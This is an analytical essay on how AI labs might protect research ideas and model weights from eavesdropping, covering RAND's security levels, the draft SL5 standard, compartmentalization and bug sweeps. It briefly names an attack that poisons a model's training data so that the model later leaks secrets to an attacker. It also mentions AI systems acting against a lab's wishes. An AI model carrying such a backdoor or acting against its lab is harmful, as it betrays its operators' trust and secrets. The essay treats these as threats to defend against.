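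By that reasoning, a lab should build a secure room only after it has dealt with the security of its network and staff. But the lab doesn't know which methods a spy would find easiest. An intelligence service that has already bribed an electrician may find it easier to bug a room than to recruit a source, and one that has failed to recruit anybody may have no other option. A room built to the government's standard can also take more than a year to plan and build, so a lab that waits for signs of bugging could go without one for that long.

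A lab's precautions against hackers can also make its meeting rooms more attractive to spies. After a break-in like the one at OpenAI, managers may tell researchers to discuss their best ideas in person instead of in chat. The advice is sensible, but it moves those ideas into a few rooms where a single microphone could pick them up.

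## Secure rooms in plans to protect model weights

Secure rooms entered the security plans for AI labs mainly as a way to protect model weights. The most detailed of these plans, a draft standard from March 2026, requires soundproof walls around every computer that can reach a lab's protected models. But it has no rule about where researchers may talk, so a lab could follow it and still discuss its best training methods in an ordinary meeting room.

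### Eavesdropping as a step towards the weights

RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists eavesdropping as one of 38 ways to attack a lab. The term covers people who listen in, hidden microphones and cameras, and taps on telephone and data lines. A microphone can't capture the weights, as a tap on a data line might, but it might pick up a password or something an attacker could use to blackmail an employee. Microphones can also pick up useful sounds from machines. In a 2023 experiment that RAND cites, researchers recorded typing with a phone's microphone and could often identify passwords from the sound.

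The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the matching OC grade. The physical measures become much stricter from SL2 upwards.

| Level | Main physical measures |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards, cameras and alarms at the office; badge readers for secure areas |
| SL3 | Searches for intruders, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices, for example every month |
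| SL4 | No phones near the computers that hold the weights; no thin walls or windows through which outsiders could spy on them |
| SL5 | Armed guards; weekly inspections of equipment for bugs and drill holes; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material |

Only SL5 calls for something like a SCIF, and RAND does not think the government needs to accredit it. RAND lists the SL3 searches under protection of the weights, so they seem to apply to data centres rather than research offices.

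Under one SL4 measure, staff should discuss the system that protects the weights only in a secure place. The measure doesn't cover research, so a researcher could still explain a new training method in the canteen, because RAND deliberately left algorithms out of the study.

RAND's other defences also depend on the size of the weights. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, so a thief would need 20 months to get a one-terabyte model out. But the same allowance is enough for the transcripts of almost two million half-hour meetings:

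50,000,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 1,850,000

At SL3, RAND would even let some engineers work freely with the weights in a room without network connections, on the assumption that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. That assumption holds for weights, but people can leave the room with ideas they remember or have written down.

### A SCIF for every researcher

In June 2024, a few days after RAND's study, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. He thought labs needed to protect their algorithmic secrets years before they needed the same protection for weights. In his view, a thief who stole the weights of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, would not gain much without the methods used to build it. But researchers were already working on the methods behind much more powerful systems, and a thief could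 steal those methods straight away.

His estimate of what the secrets were worth starts from the speed of algorithmic progress, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year:

10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

At that rate, a lab two years ahead needs a tenth of the computing power its rival needs for the same result. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, and thought the lead could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American restrictions on chip exports made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

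The annual rate is close to most of the estimates that Tadepalli compared, but the lead of several years looks too optimistic. *Situational Awareness* named reinforcement learning as one of the likely sources of the next breakthrough. That breakthrough came when OpenAI released o1, and DeepSeek published its own method four months later. The essay also predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly shown such a leak, though a careful spy would have left little evidence.

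Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could learn AI labs' secrets by going to any party in San Francisco or looking through office windows. His list of what labs would eventually need includes "all research personnel working from a SCIF", along with security clearances, constant monitoring and isolated data centres. He gave no details of the rooms and admitted that he was not an expert on government security. Working from a SCIF would protect far more conversation than RAND's measures, because secure rooms would contain the researchers as well as the machines, but it would not protect what researchers say at parties.

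In the essay, Aschenbrenner also thought that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough. A lab could vet and monitor those people closely, and it could fit them into a few secure rooms that would be too small for its whole research staff.

He compared the labs with quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret statistical methods. Several people had told him that they could give away their firm's entire advantage in an hour of conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets. This suggests that a private company can protect ideas short enough to say aloud. But trading firms in New York or London can also use contracts that temporarily bar departing staff from joining rivals, and a lab in California could not enforce those.

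### What a slowdown would cost

Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that strict security would slow the labs down. He accepted that a 10 per cent slowdown might hurt a single lab against its competitors. But he thought the United States would be better off making 90 per cent of the progress and keeping it as a lead over other countries than moving faster and having everything stolen.

This comparison assumes that thieves get everything without strict security and nothing with it. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of a lab's progress leaks, that a tenth of those leaks come from eavesdropping, and that secure rooms stop all of the eavesdropping. The lab then keeps 73 per cent of its progress to itself instead of 70. If the rooms slow research by 10 per cent, the lab is worse off than before:

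0.90 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66

If they slow it by 2 per cent, which is roughly what 100 researchers would lose by walking to the rooms and locking up their phones twice a day, the lab comes out slightly ahead:

0.98 × 0.73 ≈ 0.72

The figures are invented, but they show that a small improvement in secrecy justifies only a small loss of speed. Aschenbrenner's full programme would stop other kinds of theft too, so it could justify a larger loss.

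His second answer was that the government would eventually demand tight security anyway, and that labs that had built it up gradually would then lose less time than labs that had to do it all at once. This is a good reason to try a secure room early, since a lab could learn from one room how much its researchers dislike working in it.

### Reading rooms for outside auditors

Also in 2024, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish responded to two leaks by proposing secure rooms for the outside experts who check AI models for safety problems. A model from the French company Mistral had appeared online that January after an employee of a company with early access leaked it. Meta's LLaMA had leaked a week after Meta announced it, when only researchers and partners were supposed to have it.

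A lab could let auditors send questions to a model without giving them the weights, but Volkov and colleagues thought this made for poor audits because some tests need access to the model's inner workings. A secure reading room, which would be a SCIF with armed guards, could give auditors full access while preventing them from leaving with a copy.

The soundproofing would add little here, since the person most likely to leak the model is the auditor. The room protects the weights because nobody can memorise a terabyte. But an auditor who learned about an unpublished training method could remember it and describe it to someone that evening. Volkov and colleagues suggested a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop with no way to copy files, which has the same weakness. An auditor could take out information only as fast as they could read it on the screen, which is far too slow to steal weights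 but wouldn't stop them from stealing an idea.

They believed that such rooms could easily be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, but left the calculation for later. They also left open whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten. That uncertainty matters more for a lab's own researchers, who would work there every day, than for a few auditors on a short visit.

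### Red Zones and Black Zones

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. It is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard, version 0.1. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this does not mean that either company endorses the result.

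Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft covers know-how. Its critical assets include "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities".

The plan divides a lab's premises into Red Zones and Black Zones. The Red Zones contain an isolated network with no internet connection, which people can use only from inside a Red Zone. A Red Zone could be a hall in a data centre or an office in San Francisco. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information and can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

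Red Zones follow the government's ICD 705 rules, with some changes. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that meets Sound Group 3 or 4. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, which is stricter than the government's advice to avoid windows where possible. Any required windows must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical spying. Red Zones must also have radio shielding, which the government's 2021 specification requires only in some cases.

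The government's acoustic rules are meant only to prevent accidental overhearing, so Thiergart and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that the soundproofing "prevents eavesdropping through the perimeter". SL5 is supposed to stop the most capable states, which would certainly use listening equipment.

The draft also bans microphones, cameras and video-meeting equipment from Red Zones. This removes a common way to bug a room and means Sound Group 3 would often be enough under the government's rules, which require Group 4 mainly for amplified speech. But a team with members in two cities could exchange only written messages over the isolated network. To talk, they would have to travel or hold the call from somewhere less secure.

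The entry rules would also make it difficult for researchers to work in a Red Zone. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two of them must be there at all times. The highest level is for people with direct responsibility for the weights, so most researchers would presumably need an escort to sit at their own desks. A lab could give many more people the highest level, but that would make the level less selective.

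### Who approves the room

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms, so a lab does not need a government sponsor. But either one works for the company and may face pressure from executives who want researchers back at work.

How much of ICD 705 a lab must follow depends on which threats it prioritizes. It could focus on theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or add sabotage, AI systems that act against the lab's wishes, and theft of algorithms. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which rules a lab could drop if it chose the shorter list. The draft's construction rules call for soundproofing and mention no exception, though a lab with the shorter list might argue that it could do without soundproofing because nobody can steal weights by listening to a meeting.

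### A training method in an ordinary meeting room

Suppose a lab has adopted the whole draft and counts theft of algorithms among its threats. A researcher there has no access to the isolated network but has thought of a better way to train models, and explains it to three colleagues in an ordinary meeting room with a glass wall.

The method probably counts as protected information, which is the draft's term for "covered models and secrets". Covered models are those the lab has decided need SL5 protection. The draft does not define secrets precisely, but a valuable training method fits its list of critical assets.

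It is less clear that the conversation has to take place in a Red Zone. The draft describes Red Zones in two ways. One description covers areas where protected information may be "processed or stored". Security specialists would normally take this to mean computers and documents, although someone could argue that four people working through an idea are processing it. The other description requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a Red Zone. The meeting room contains no such system, so it fits the definition of a Black Zone, which has no acoustic requirements.

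The draft therefore probably doesn't cover this conversation. The researcher would have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the draft requires of staff at every sensitivity level, but the agreement wouldn't stop others from overhearing.

The government's rules avoid this problem by normally requiring a SCIF for discussing classified intelligence, as well as for storing or processing it. Thiergart and colleagues could fix it by adding "or discussed" to their first description of a Red Zone. But the four researchers would then probably need an escort, and nobody could join them by video. A simpler room, with soundproofing and a ban on phones but no connection to the isolated network, would probably suit research meetings better.

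If the same four people talked at desks in a Red Zone, its walls would protect their conversation. A lab that moved all its researchers onto the isolated network would protect much of their talk as a side effect, but only while they were inside the secure area.

The draft's main technical defence would not protect the idea either. It physically limits how much data can leave the most sensitive part of the network, which holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that this works only if the models are much larger than the outputs researchers need. They also suggest sending experiment plans out of this area so that less capable models elsewhere on the isolated network can carry them out. An experiment plan may be exactly what a rival wants, and it is small enough to pass through almost any limit.

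Version 0.1 is only part of the eventual standard. Later versions will draw on existing US government rules for high-security systems, and those rules could add restrictions on where staff may talk.

### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list five open questions about physical security. These include how to classify Red Zones for protection against escaping electronic signals, how much shielding the computer racks need, and whether the machines with the weights need a separate rack, room or building. They also ask how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. Isolating these systems could matter for conversations too, since ducts carry voices.

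The last question is whether a company's certification of its own rooms gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. None of the five questions is about where people may discuss research. However, Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, with additional rules for AI data centres and secure rooms at AI companies. Those rules would be a natural place to cover where research discussions may happen.

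Ordinary data centre standards offer even less help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. The standards rarely call for enough protection against escaping signals, except in classified settings. The other main gaps concern networks, chips, suppliers, saved copies of models and the detection of attacks. The review recommends starting from an established set of government controls and adding rules for AI, as the SL5 draft does.

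The review is limited to data centres that companies use only for training, where presumably few people discuss new ideas. That limit is sensible for such a review, but a lab that improved security only at its data centres would leave the offices where its researchers talk no better protected.

### Doubts about reaching SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most damage productivity, collaboration and company culture.

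Supporters of strong security also doubt whether labs can achieve it. Aschenbrenner reported one expert's estimate that, even after a private-sector crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its web page introducing the project, that unless labs change course, they will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

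That would be too late for a lab that is close to fully automating its research, the situation the draft is mainly meant for. Thiergart and colleagues themselves note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, while the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

These protections could also slow work considerably. Researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because the lab would have to test and sign every program first. To move large amounts of data between these machines at different sites, the lab would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which would be a serious handicap for a company that can't fit enough chips into one place.

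A single secure meeting room has few of these drawbacks. A lab could build one without isolating its network or changing how it trains models, so it could reject SL5 as unrealistic and still decide the room was worthwhile. But RAND warned that more protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

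## RAND's 2026 proposal for protecting research ideas

RAND's July 2026 study includes rules about where researchers may talk, which the draft SL5 standard lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what a lab would need to protect an idea from a given class of attacker. To stop an ordinary operation by a leading state-backed group, researchers would have to discuss their most sensitive ideas in soundproof rooms. To stop a leading state's top-priority operation, the lab would need buildings that meet the government's SCIF standard, and its staff could not discuss those ideas anywhere else. Weaker levels of protection do not include soundproofing. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worth the cost.

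### Twenty experts and one AI researcher

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The twenty included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in spying through human sources and three in hardware security, but only one AI researcher. The group could therefore judge how a spy might get a microphone into a room better than how valuable the recorded conversations would be or how much the precautions would hinder research.

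RAND also held eight 45-minute interviews. It later asked participants and Frontier Model Forum attendees to comment on a draft. The forum is an industry body for leading AI companies.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether each attack method was feasible and whether a lab could counter it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to see whether each security level was too weak or too strong.

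A score like this measures how many experts agree, and says little about how easy an attack is. The study doesn't give the conversion formula, but suppose it simply spreads the share of yes answers over the scale. If 15 of the 20 experts think a state-backed group could bug a meeting room, the score is:

1 + 4 × (15 ÷ 20) = 4

The result would be the same whether those 15 thought the job was trivial or just about possible.

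The experts' score for microphones would still be useful, but the study doesn't include any of their scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalization. Readers can't tell how the experts rated listening compared with bribery, or which grade of attacker they thought could plant a bug.

### Six new ways to steal an idea

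The study lists 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding microphones or cameras inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- elicitation
- learning secrets from former employees
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach

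The 2024 study already included hidden microphones under eavesdropping, but they matter more for protecting ideas, because a microphone may be all someone needs to steal one. In stealing weights, it is at most a small step in a much larger operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat defending against visual and audio surveillance as a high priority for protecting insights.

Some of the proposal's best evidence concerns visual spying. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around the workplace. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2021 attackers got into security cameras that the company Verkada had supplied to its customers. A rival who can see a whiteboard through a camera can read the exact settings of an experiment, which a microphone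 might pick up wrongly or not at all. If a lab soundproofs a room but keeps its glass wall, a rival can still look in, which is easier than listening.

The experts were most worried about spying through people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. They also thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks. The study's examples, none of which requires a microphone, are exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff and tampering with widely used software.

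### Where soundproofing comes in

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of the five grades of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and builds on the matching security level for model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions against listening and watching |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | None |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Security training; no sensitive ideas over insecure channels such as personal email |
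| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Blinds, films or partitions so that outsiders can't see screens and whiteboards |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive talk; noise on windows; radio shielding; no personal electronics in certain areas; no Wi-Fi |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Buildings that meet the SCIF standard; no discussion outside approved areas |

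ISL3 adds 37 measures. RAND classes only one of them as physical security, and that one addresses visual spying. This is surprising because ISL3 is meant to stop industrial spies with budgets of up to $1 million, who could afford a directional microphone or a bribe for someone who installs video equipment. ISL3 also bans personal devices for research work but does not prohibit phones in meetings. The experts may have thought industrial spies would always find an easier method, but this is hard to know without the scores.

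Soundproofing first appears in ISL4, which adds 39 measures. Researchers may discuss "extremely sensitive insights" only in dedicated, acoustically isolated rooms. External windows need masking against acoustic and other surveillance, and noise generators make it harder to learn from the sounds or signals that equipment gives off. RAND also suggests radio shielding for places such as secure meeting rooms.

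An ISL4 room would have most of what an embassy's room has, but there are some gaps:

- **The walls have no required rating.** The study doesn't say how much sound they must block, so a lab would have to choose a figure, for example one of the government's two Sound Groups.
- **Company laptops may come in.** The ban on electronics in the most secure areas covers personal and unapproved devices. A laptop that the company manages is still allowed, and a hacker who controls it can use its microphone.
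- **The new measures don't include regular bug sweeps of meeting rooms.** ISL4 adds sensors for unusual radio signals and scans for unknown devices on the network. Neither would find a recorder that stores sound until somebody collects it. The Moscow carving would also have been silent most of the time. ISL4 inherits the searches for unauthorised devices in RAND's weights study, but those seem to be for data centres.

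A lab could fix all three cheaply. Deciding which conversations belong in the secure room is harder. Researchers often have an idea in the middle of a conversation about something else, and nobody has classified it yet. By the time someone realises the idea is extremely sensitive and suggests moving there, the researcher has already said it aloud.

ISL5 avoids this problem by confining all work on the protected ideas to secure areas. The buildings must meet the government's physical and technical standards for SCIFs, and staff may not share insights elsewhere, even in personal conversation. This covers the four researchers in an ordinary meeting room, whom the draft SL5 standard seems to miss. But the acoustic part of the government's standard only guards against accidental overhearing, so a lab that faces the most capable spies would still need the window masking, shielding and device bans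 from ISL4. It would also have to trust staff not to discuss the ideas at home, where it can't check.

### What the staff would have to accept

The rooms come with rules that would affect researchers' lives much more than soundproofing. At ISL4, the lab would monitor staff who handle critical ideas, using data such as building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of their communications. Staff with access to the ideas would need approval for foreign trips, and those with access to the most sensitive ones would have to report any relationship that might expose them to pressure. The lab would review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. It could search people's bags and clothing as they left a secure area. Staff could connect remotely only from a few approved offices, so they couldn't work from home.

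People in the most privileged roles would also have to take holidays and change duties periodically. Someone else then does their job for a while and may notice if they have been misusing it.

At ISL5, only people with clearances from a single country, or an equivalent check, could work on certain ideas, and only at secure company premises. The lab might bar some staff from traveling to certain places and require them to live on or next to the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions would severely limit how a lab operates, and that some might need the government's help.

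A lab that builds a soundproof room without these rules has not reached ISL4. The room closes one route for leaks, but someone who was in the meeting can still work from a hotel abroad the next day. The rules could also cause a leak, because researchers who find them unbearable can leave for a competitor, and RAND's experts thought even amateurs could exploit what former employees know.

### Dr. Chen's question

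Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalization the central principle of protecting ideas. It means splitting knowledge so that each person or system has only the part it needs. They illustrate it with an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Another team chooses the training data, and one of its members, Dr. Chen, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

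At a company without compartments, Dr. Chen asks a colleague about the recipe over Slack. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the messages are encrypted and the company logs them, but any employee can still open the recipe, so she reads all of it.

At ISL2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe, because Dr. Chen doesn't need it.

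The higher levels make this arrangement harder to bypass. At ISL3 each team's knowledge has a codeword, ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for Dr. Chen's. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer and raises an alert because the transfer is the first of its kind. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, the copy carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient, and the teams' data is encrypted with separate keys. At ISL5 Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a removable drive, with two people required to be present.

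If Dr. Chen has only the summary, a spy can't hear the full recipe from her, even by bugging the soundproof room where her team meets. If she had read the recipe, she might explain it to her colleagues there, and the spy would hear it.

Compartmentalization also reduces the number of people who could give the idea away. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting it from any one person who knows it, whether through a hacked account, a bribe or a careless remark. If 50 people know it, and the chances are independent, the attacker's overall chance is:

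1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If only ten people know it:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the effect is large for any similar figure. Most of the gain in Dr. Chen's case comes at ISL2, where a manager decides not to share the recipe. This requires no construction and almost no new technology, but the manager must make the right decision every time, so the later levels add technical controls.

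The example works well because the recipe is large and Dr. Chen's question is narrow. A one-sentence idea is harder to divide. If the secret is that rewarding only the final answer works, a useful summary would give it away. The lab can still limit who hears it, but those people have to talk to each other, and a microphone in their room would pick up the whole idea. Soundproofing and bug sweeps therefore still matter for short ideas, though compartments reduce the number of rooms that need protection.

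Splitting up knowledge can also prevent discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several boundaries, including one between new model designs and methods of processing training data. A lab with that boundary might have taken longer to find the Chinchilla result, which was about the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Follow-up questions would also add delay. If every exchange at ISL5 took two days, Dr. Chen's original question and three more would take eight days, instead of ten minutes at a colleague's desk.

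### Why the experts disagreed about acoustic measures

Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, shielded buildings and protection against escaping signals, were necessary or worth the cost. Most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how many people were on each side and give little of the experts' reasoning, but there is a good case for both views.

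The sceptics can point out that states have easier ways to catch up, such as distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers to many questions. US security agencies say that Chinese AI companies do this to American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation needs no spy in the building, but it is only a partial substitute for eavesdropping. It can copy what a finished model does, but it won't reveal a method that a lab is still discussing and hasn't used in a product.

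The labs also seem to have more urgent problems. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting weights. Anthropic disputes the report's description of the assessments and says RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If the assessments are roughly right, neither company could reach ISL4 just by building more secure rooms, because ISL4 also includes the level 4 measures for weights.

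The intelligence experts can reply that states have bugged rooms for decades and that a cybersecurity expert would rarely see the evidence. People who have worked for an intelligence service may know of operations that never became public. They may also be used to working in taxpayer-funded SCIFs and think it natural for everyone with secrets to have one.

RAND's view of the threat has some support in the industry. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made such hires. Constantin also reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. This is evidence that the companies take spies seriously, but not that the spies use microphones.

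The time needed to prepare is a stronger argument, because a secure room can take more than a year to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list building changes for acoustic privacy among the measures a lab should start early if it expects to need ISL4.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what spies would do if other methods stopped working. Suppose that in one year a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing an idea by hacking, a 20 per cent chance of getting it through staff and a 2 per cent chance of overhearing it. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three as independent:

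1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 45%

If the lab makes eavesdropping impossible, the risk falls by only about one percentage point, to 44 per cent. Now suppose the lab has cut the risk from hacking to 3 per cent and the risk from staff to 2 per cent. The state responds by putting more effort into listening, which raises that chance to 10 per cent:

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 14%

Preventing eavesdropping would now reduce the risk to about 5 per cent, a much larger benefit. But if the state didn't switch to microphones and the chance of overhearing stayed at 2 per cent, the benefit would be only about two percentage points.

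If a state can still break into a lab's network, the sceptics have the better argument against expensive measures such as shielding a whole building. Their argument is weaker against one quiet room without windows or phones. The study mentions soundproofing together with shielded facilities, so it is unclear how many sceptics would object to such a room on its own.

The experts also disagreed about measures that would slow research down, but here they mostly accepted each other's facts. Neither side denied that strong security was needed or that it would be disruptive. They differed over whether a particular lab's ideas were valuable enough to justify the disruption, which may be why the group's lack of AI researchers matters most on this point.

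### What RAND leaves to the labs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which ideas deserve protection, by weighing an idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. They don't estimate how much damage the theft of a particular idea would do. This is reasonable for a framework that has to suit many companies, but it means that a lab can't use the RAND study to find out whether it needs a soundproof room. The study only lists the room among its measures for stopping a leading state.

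RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level, which gives little help to a lab that can't afford all of them. The soundproof room is on the same list as compulsory holidays and quantum-resistant encryption. A security manager who could introduce only ten of the 39 new measures in ISL4 would have to choose them without knowing which ten prevent the most theft. The study also gives no prices for these measures.

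The expert ratings are also getting old. They come from a May 2025 workshop, before AI agents did so much of the labs' research and before this autumn's rise in AI-assisted hacking. Both changes probably make written records more attractive to thieves than they were then.

The study seems to have received no detailed public response in the four and a half months since its publication. The Financial Times reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, but these used RAND's older scale for protecting model weights. A company can score well on that scale even if its researchers discuss unpublished methods in a café. Neither company seems to have a public rating on the newer scale for protecting ideas.

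## What Anthropic and OpenAI have done about talk in their offices

In 2024 Anthropic announced a plan to search its premises regularly for hidden listening devices. OpenAI reportedly told staff working on a secret model to check who else was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI's rule addresses a different problem, which is colleagues outside the project overhearing secrets, and neither measure requires a soundproof room.

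### Anthropic's plan for bug sweeps

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its precautions to how dangerous its models could be. In October 2024, alongside the second version of the policy, Anthropic described the protections it was planning for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

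Anthropic's plan included regular bug sweeps of "physical spaces", with additional sweeps after particular events, threats or incidents. Anthropic also planned to search its premises for intruders and to have testers try to break in. The plan also limited which employees could see training techniques and settings, so it covered more than model weights.

Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding". It also wrote that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which, so an outsider can't tell whether the sweeps had begun.

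Some readers first heard of the sweeps in March 2025, when Anthropic updated the policy again. That update was about which model capabilities should trigger stronger protections, and the company's summary of it doesn't mention sweeps. CNBC's article, republished by NBC Miami as *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, at first presented some of the October measures as new and later carried a correction. Anthropic confirmed to CNBC that it had set up two other parts of the October plan, a risk council of executives and an in-house security team, but the article reports no such confirmation for the sweeps.

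### What a sweep can find

A sweep team uses several methods because each one misses some kinds of device.

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Radio scan, comparing signals inside the room with those outside | A bug that is transmitting | A bug that is switched off, stores its recordings, or hides its signal among the office Wi-Fi |
| Non-linear junction detector, which sends out a radio signal and picks up the distinctive echo from electronic components | Electronics in walls and furniture, even without power | A bug inside equipment that is supposed to be there |
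| Thermal camera | A device that gives off heat | One that uses very little power or sits deep in a wall |
| Tests on telephone, network and power lines | Taps, and bugs that send sound along a cable | Anything with its own battery |
| Search by hand, sometimes with X-rays | Devices behind sockets, above ceiling tiles and in furniture | Whatever the team doesn't open |

The junction detector is the most useful of these against a recorder that doesn't transmit. But it also reacts to rusty metal and to the lamps, screens and other electronics that fill a modern meeting room. It would probably not have found the carving in Moscow, which had no electronic components to produce an echo.

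A sweep is also a poor defence against hacked software. If a hacker has taken over the room's video system, the team will find a microphone where it expects one and have no reason to suspect it, so someone would have to examine the system's software or remove the system from the room. The same is true of the phones and laptops that people bring to the next meeting. A sweep of the room also misses a microphone pressed against the other side of the wall, so the team would have to search the neighbouring rooms too.

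### How long a bug would last

A sweep shows only that the team found nothing that day. A cleaner could leave a device the next morning, and it could record until the next sweep.

Suppose a lab sweeps a room every three months, each sweep has a 70 per cent chance of finding a bug, and a spy plants one at a random time. It takes a month and a half on average until the first sweep. If that one fails, the bug stays for another three months, and so on:

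3 ÷ 2 + 3 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.8 months

In a room where people talk for 2,000 hours a year, the bug would record about 460 hours before anyone found it. With yearly sweeps it would stay hidden for 11 months on average, and with monthly sweeps, slightly less than a month. The 70 per cent detection rate is invented, and the calculation probably makes sweeps look more effective than they are, because a team that missed a device once will probably miss it again with the same equipment.

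If the device transmits, the spy keeps everything it sent before the team found it. Quarterly sweeps would do little to protect an idea that stays valuable for only four months, but they would stop the spy from collecting later ideas. They also make bugging harder, because somebody has to get back into the building to replace the device.

A fixed schedule for bug sweeps is a weakness if eavesdroppers learn it. In Moscow, the Americans found the bugged carving only after their technician arrived disguised as a guest. An AI lab could have the same problem if it books a sweep by email and a hacker reads the message.

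The extra sweeps in Anthropic's plan may be more useful than the regular ones. A lab could sweep a room on the morning of an important meeting, have someone stay in it until the meeting starts, and leave all electronics outside. That protects one conversation quite well against planted devices, even in an ordinary room. To keep the room free of devices for months, the lab would also have to lock it and control who goes in.

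### Spies outside the standard

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six ways an attacker might get at model weights. One is to break into an office to steal devices or plant "surveillance implants", or to coerce employees into helping.

The report summarises the office defences as layered security, monitoring and guest management, along with secure destruction of storage media. It doesn't mention bug sweeps, but it describes only a selection of more than 100 new controls, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic had dropped them. The report gives more detail on measures for computers, such as requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Like RAND's version, the speed limit doesn't protect spoken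 ideas.

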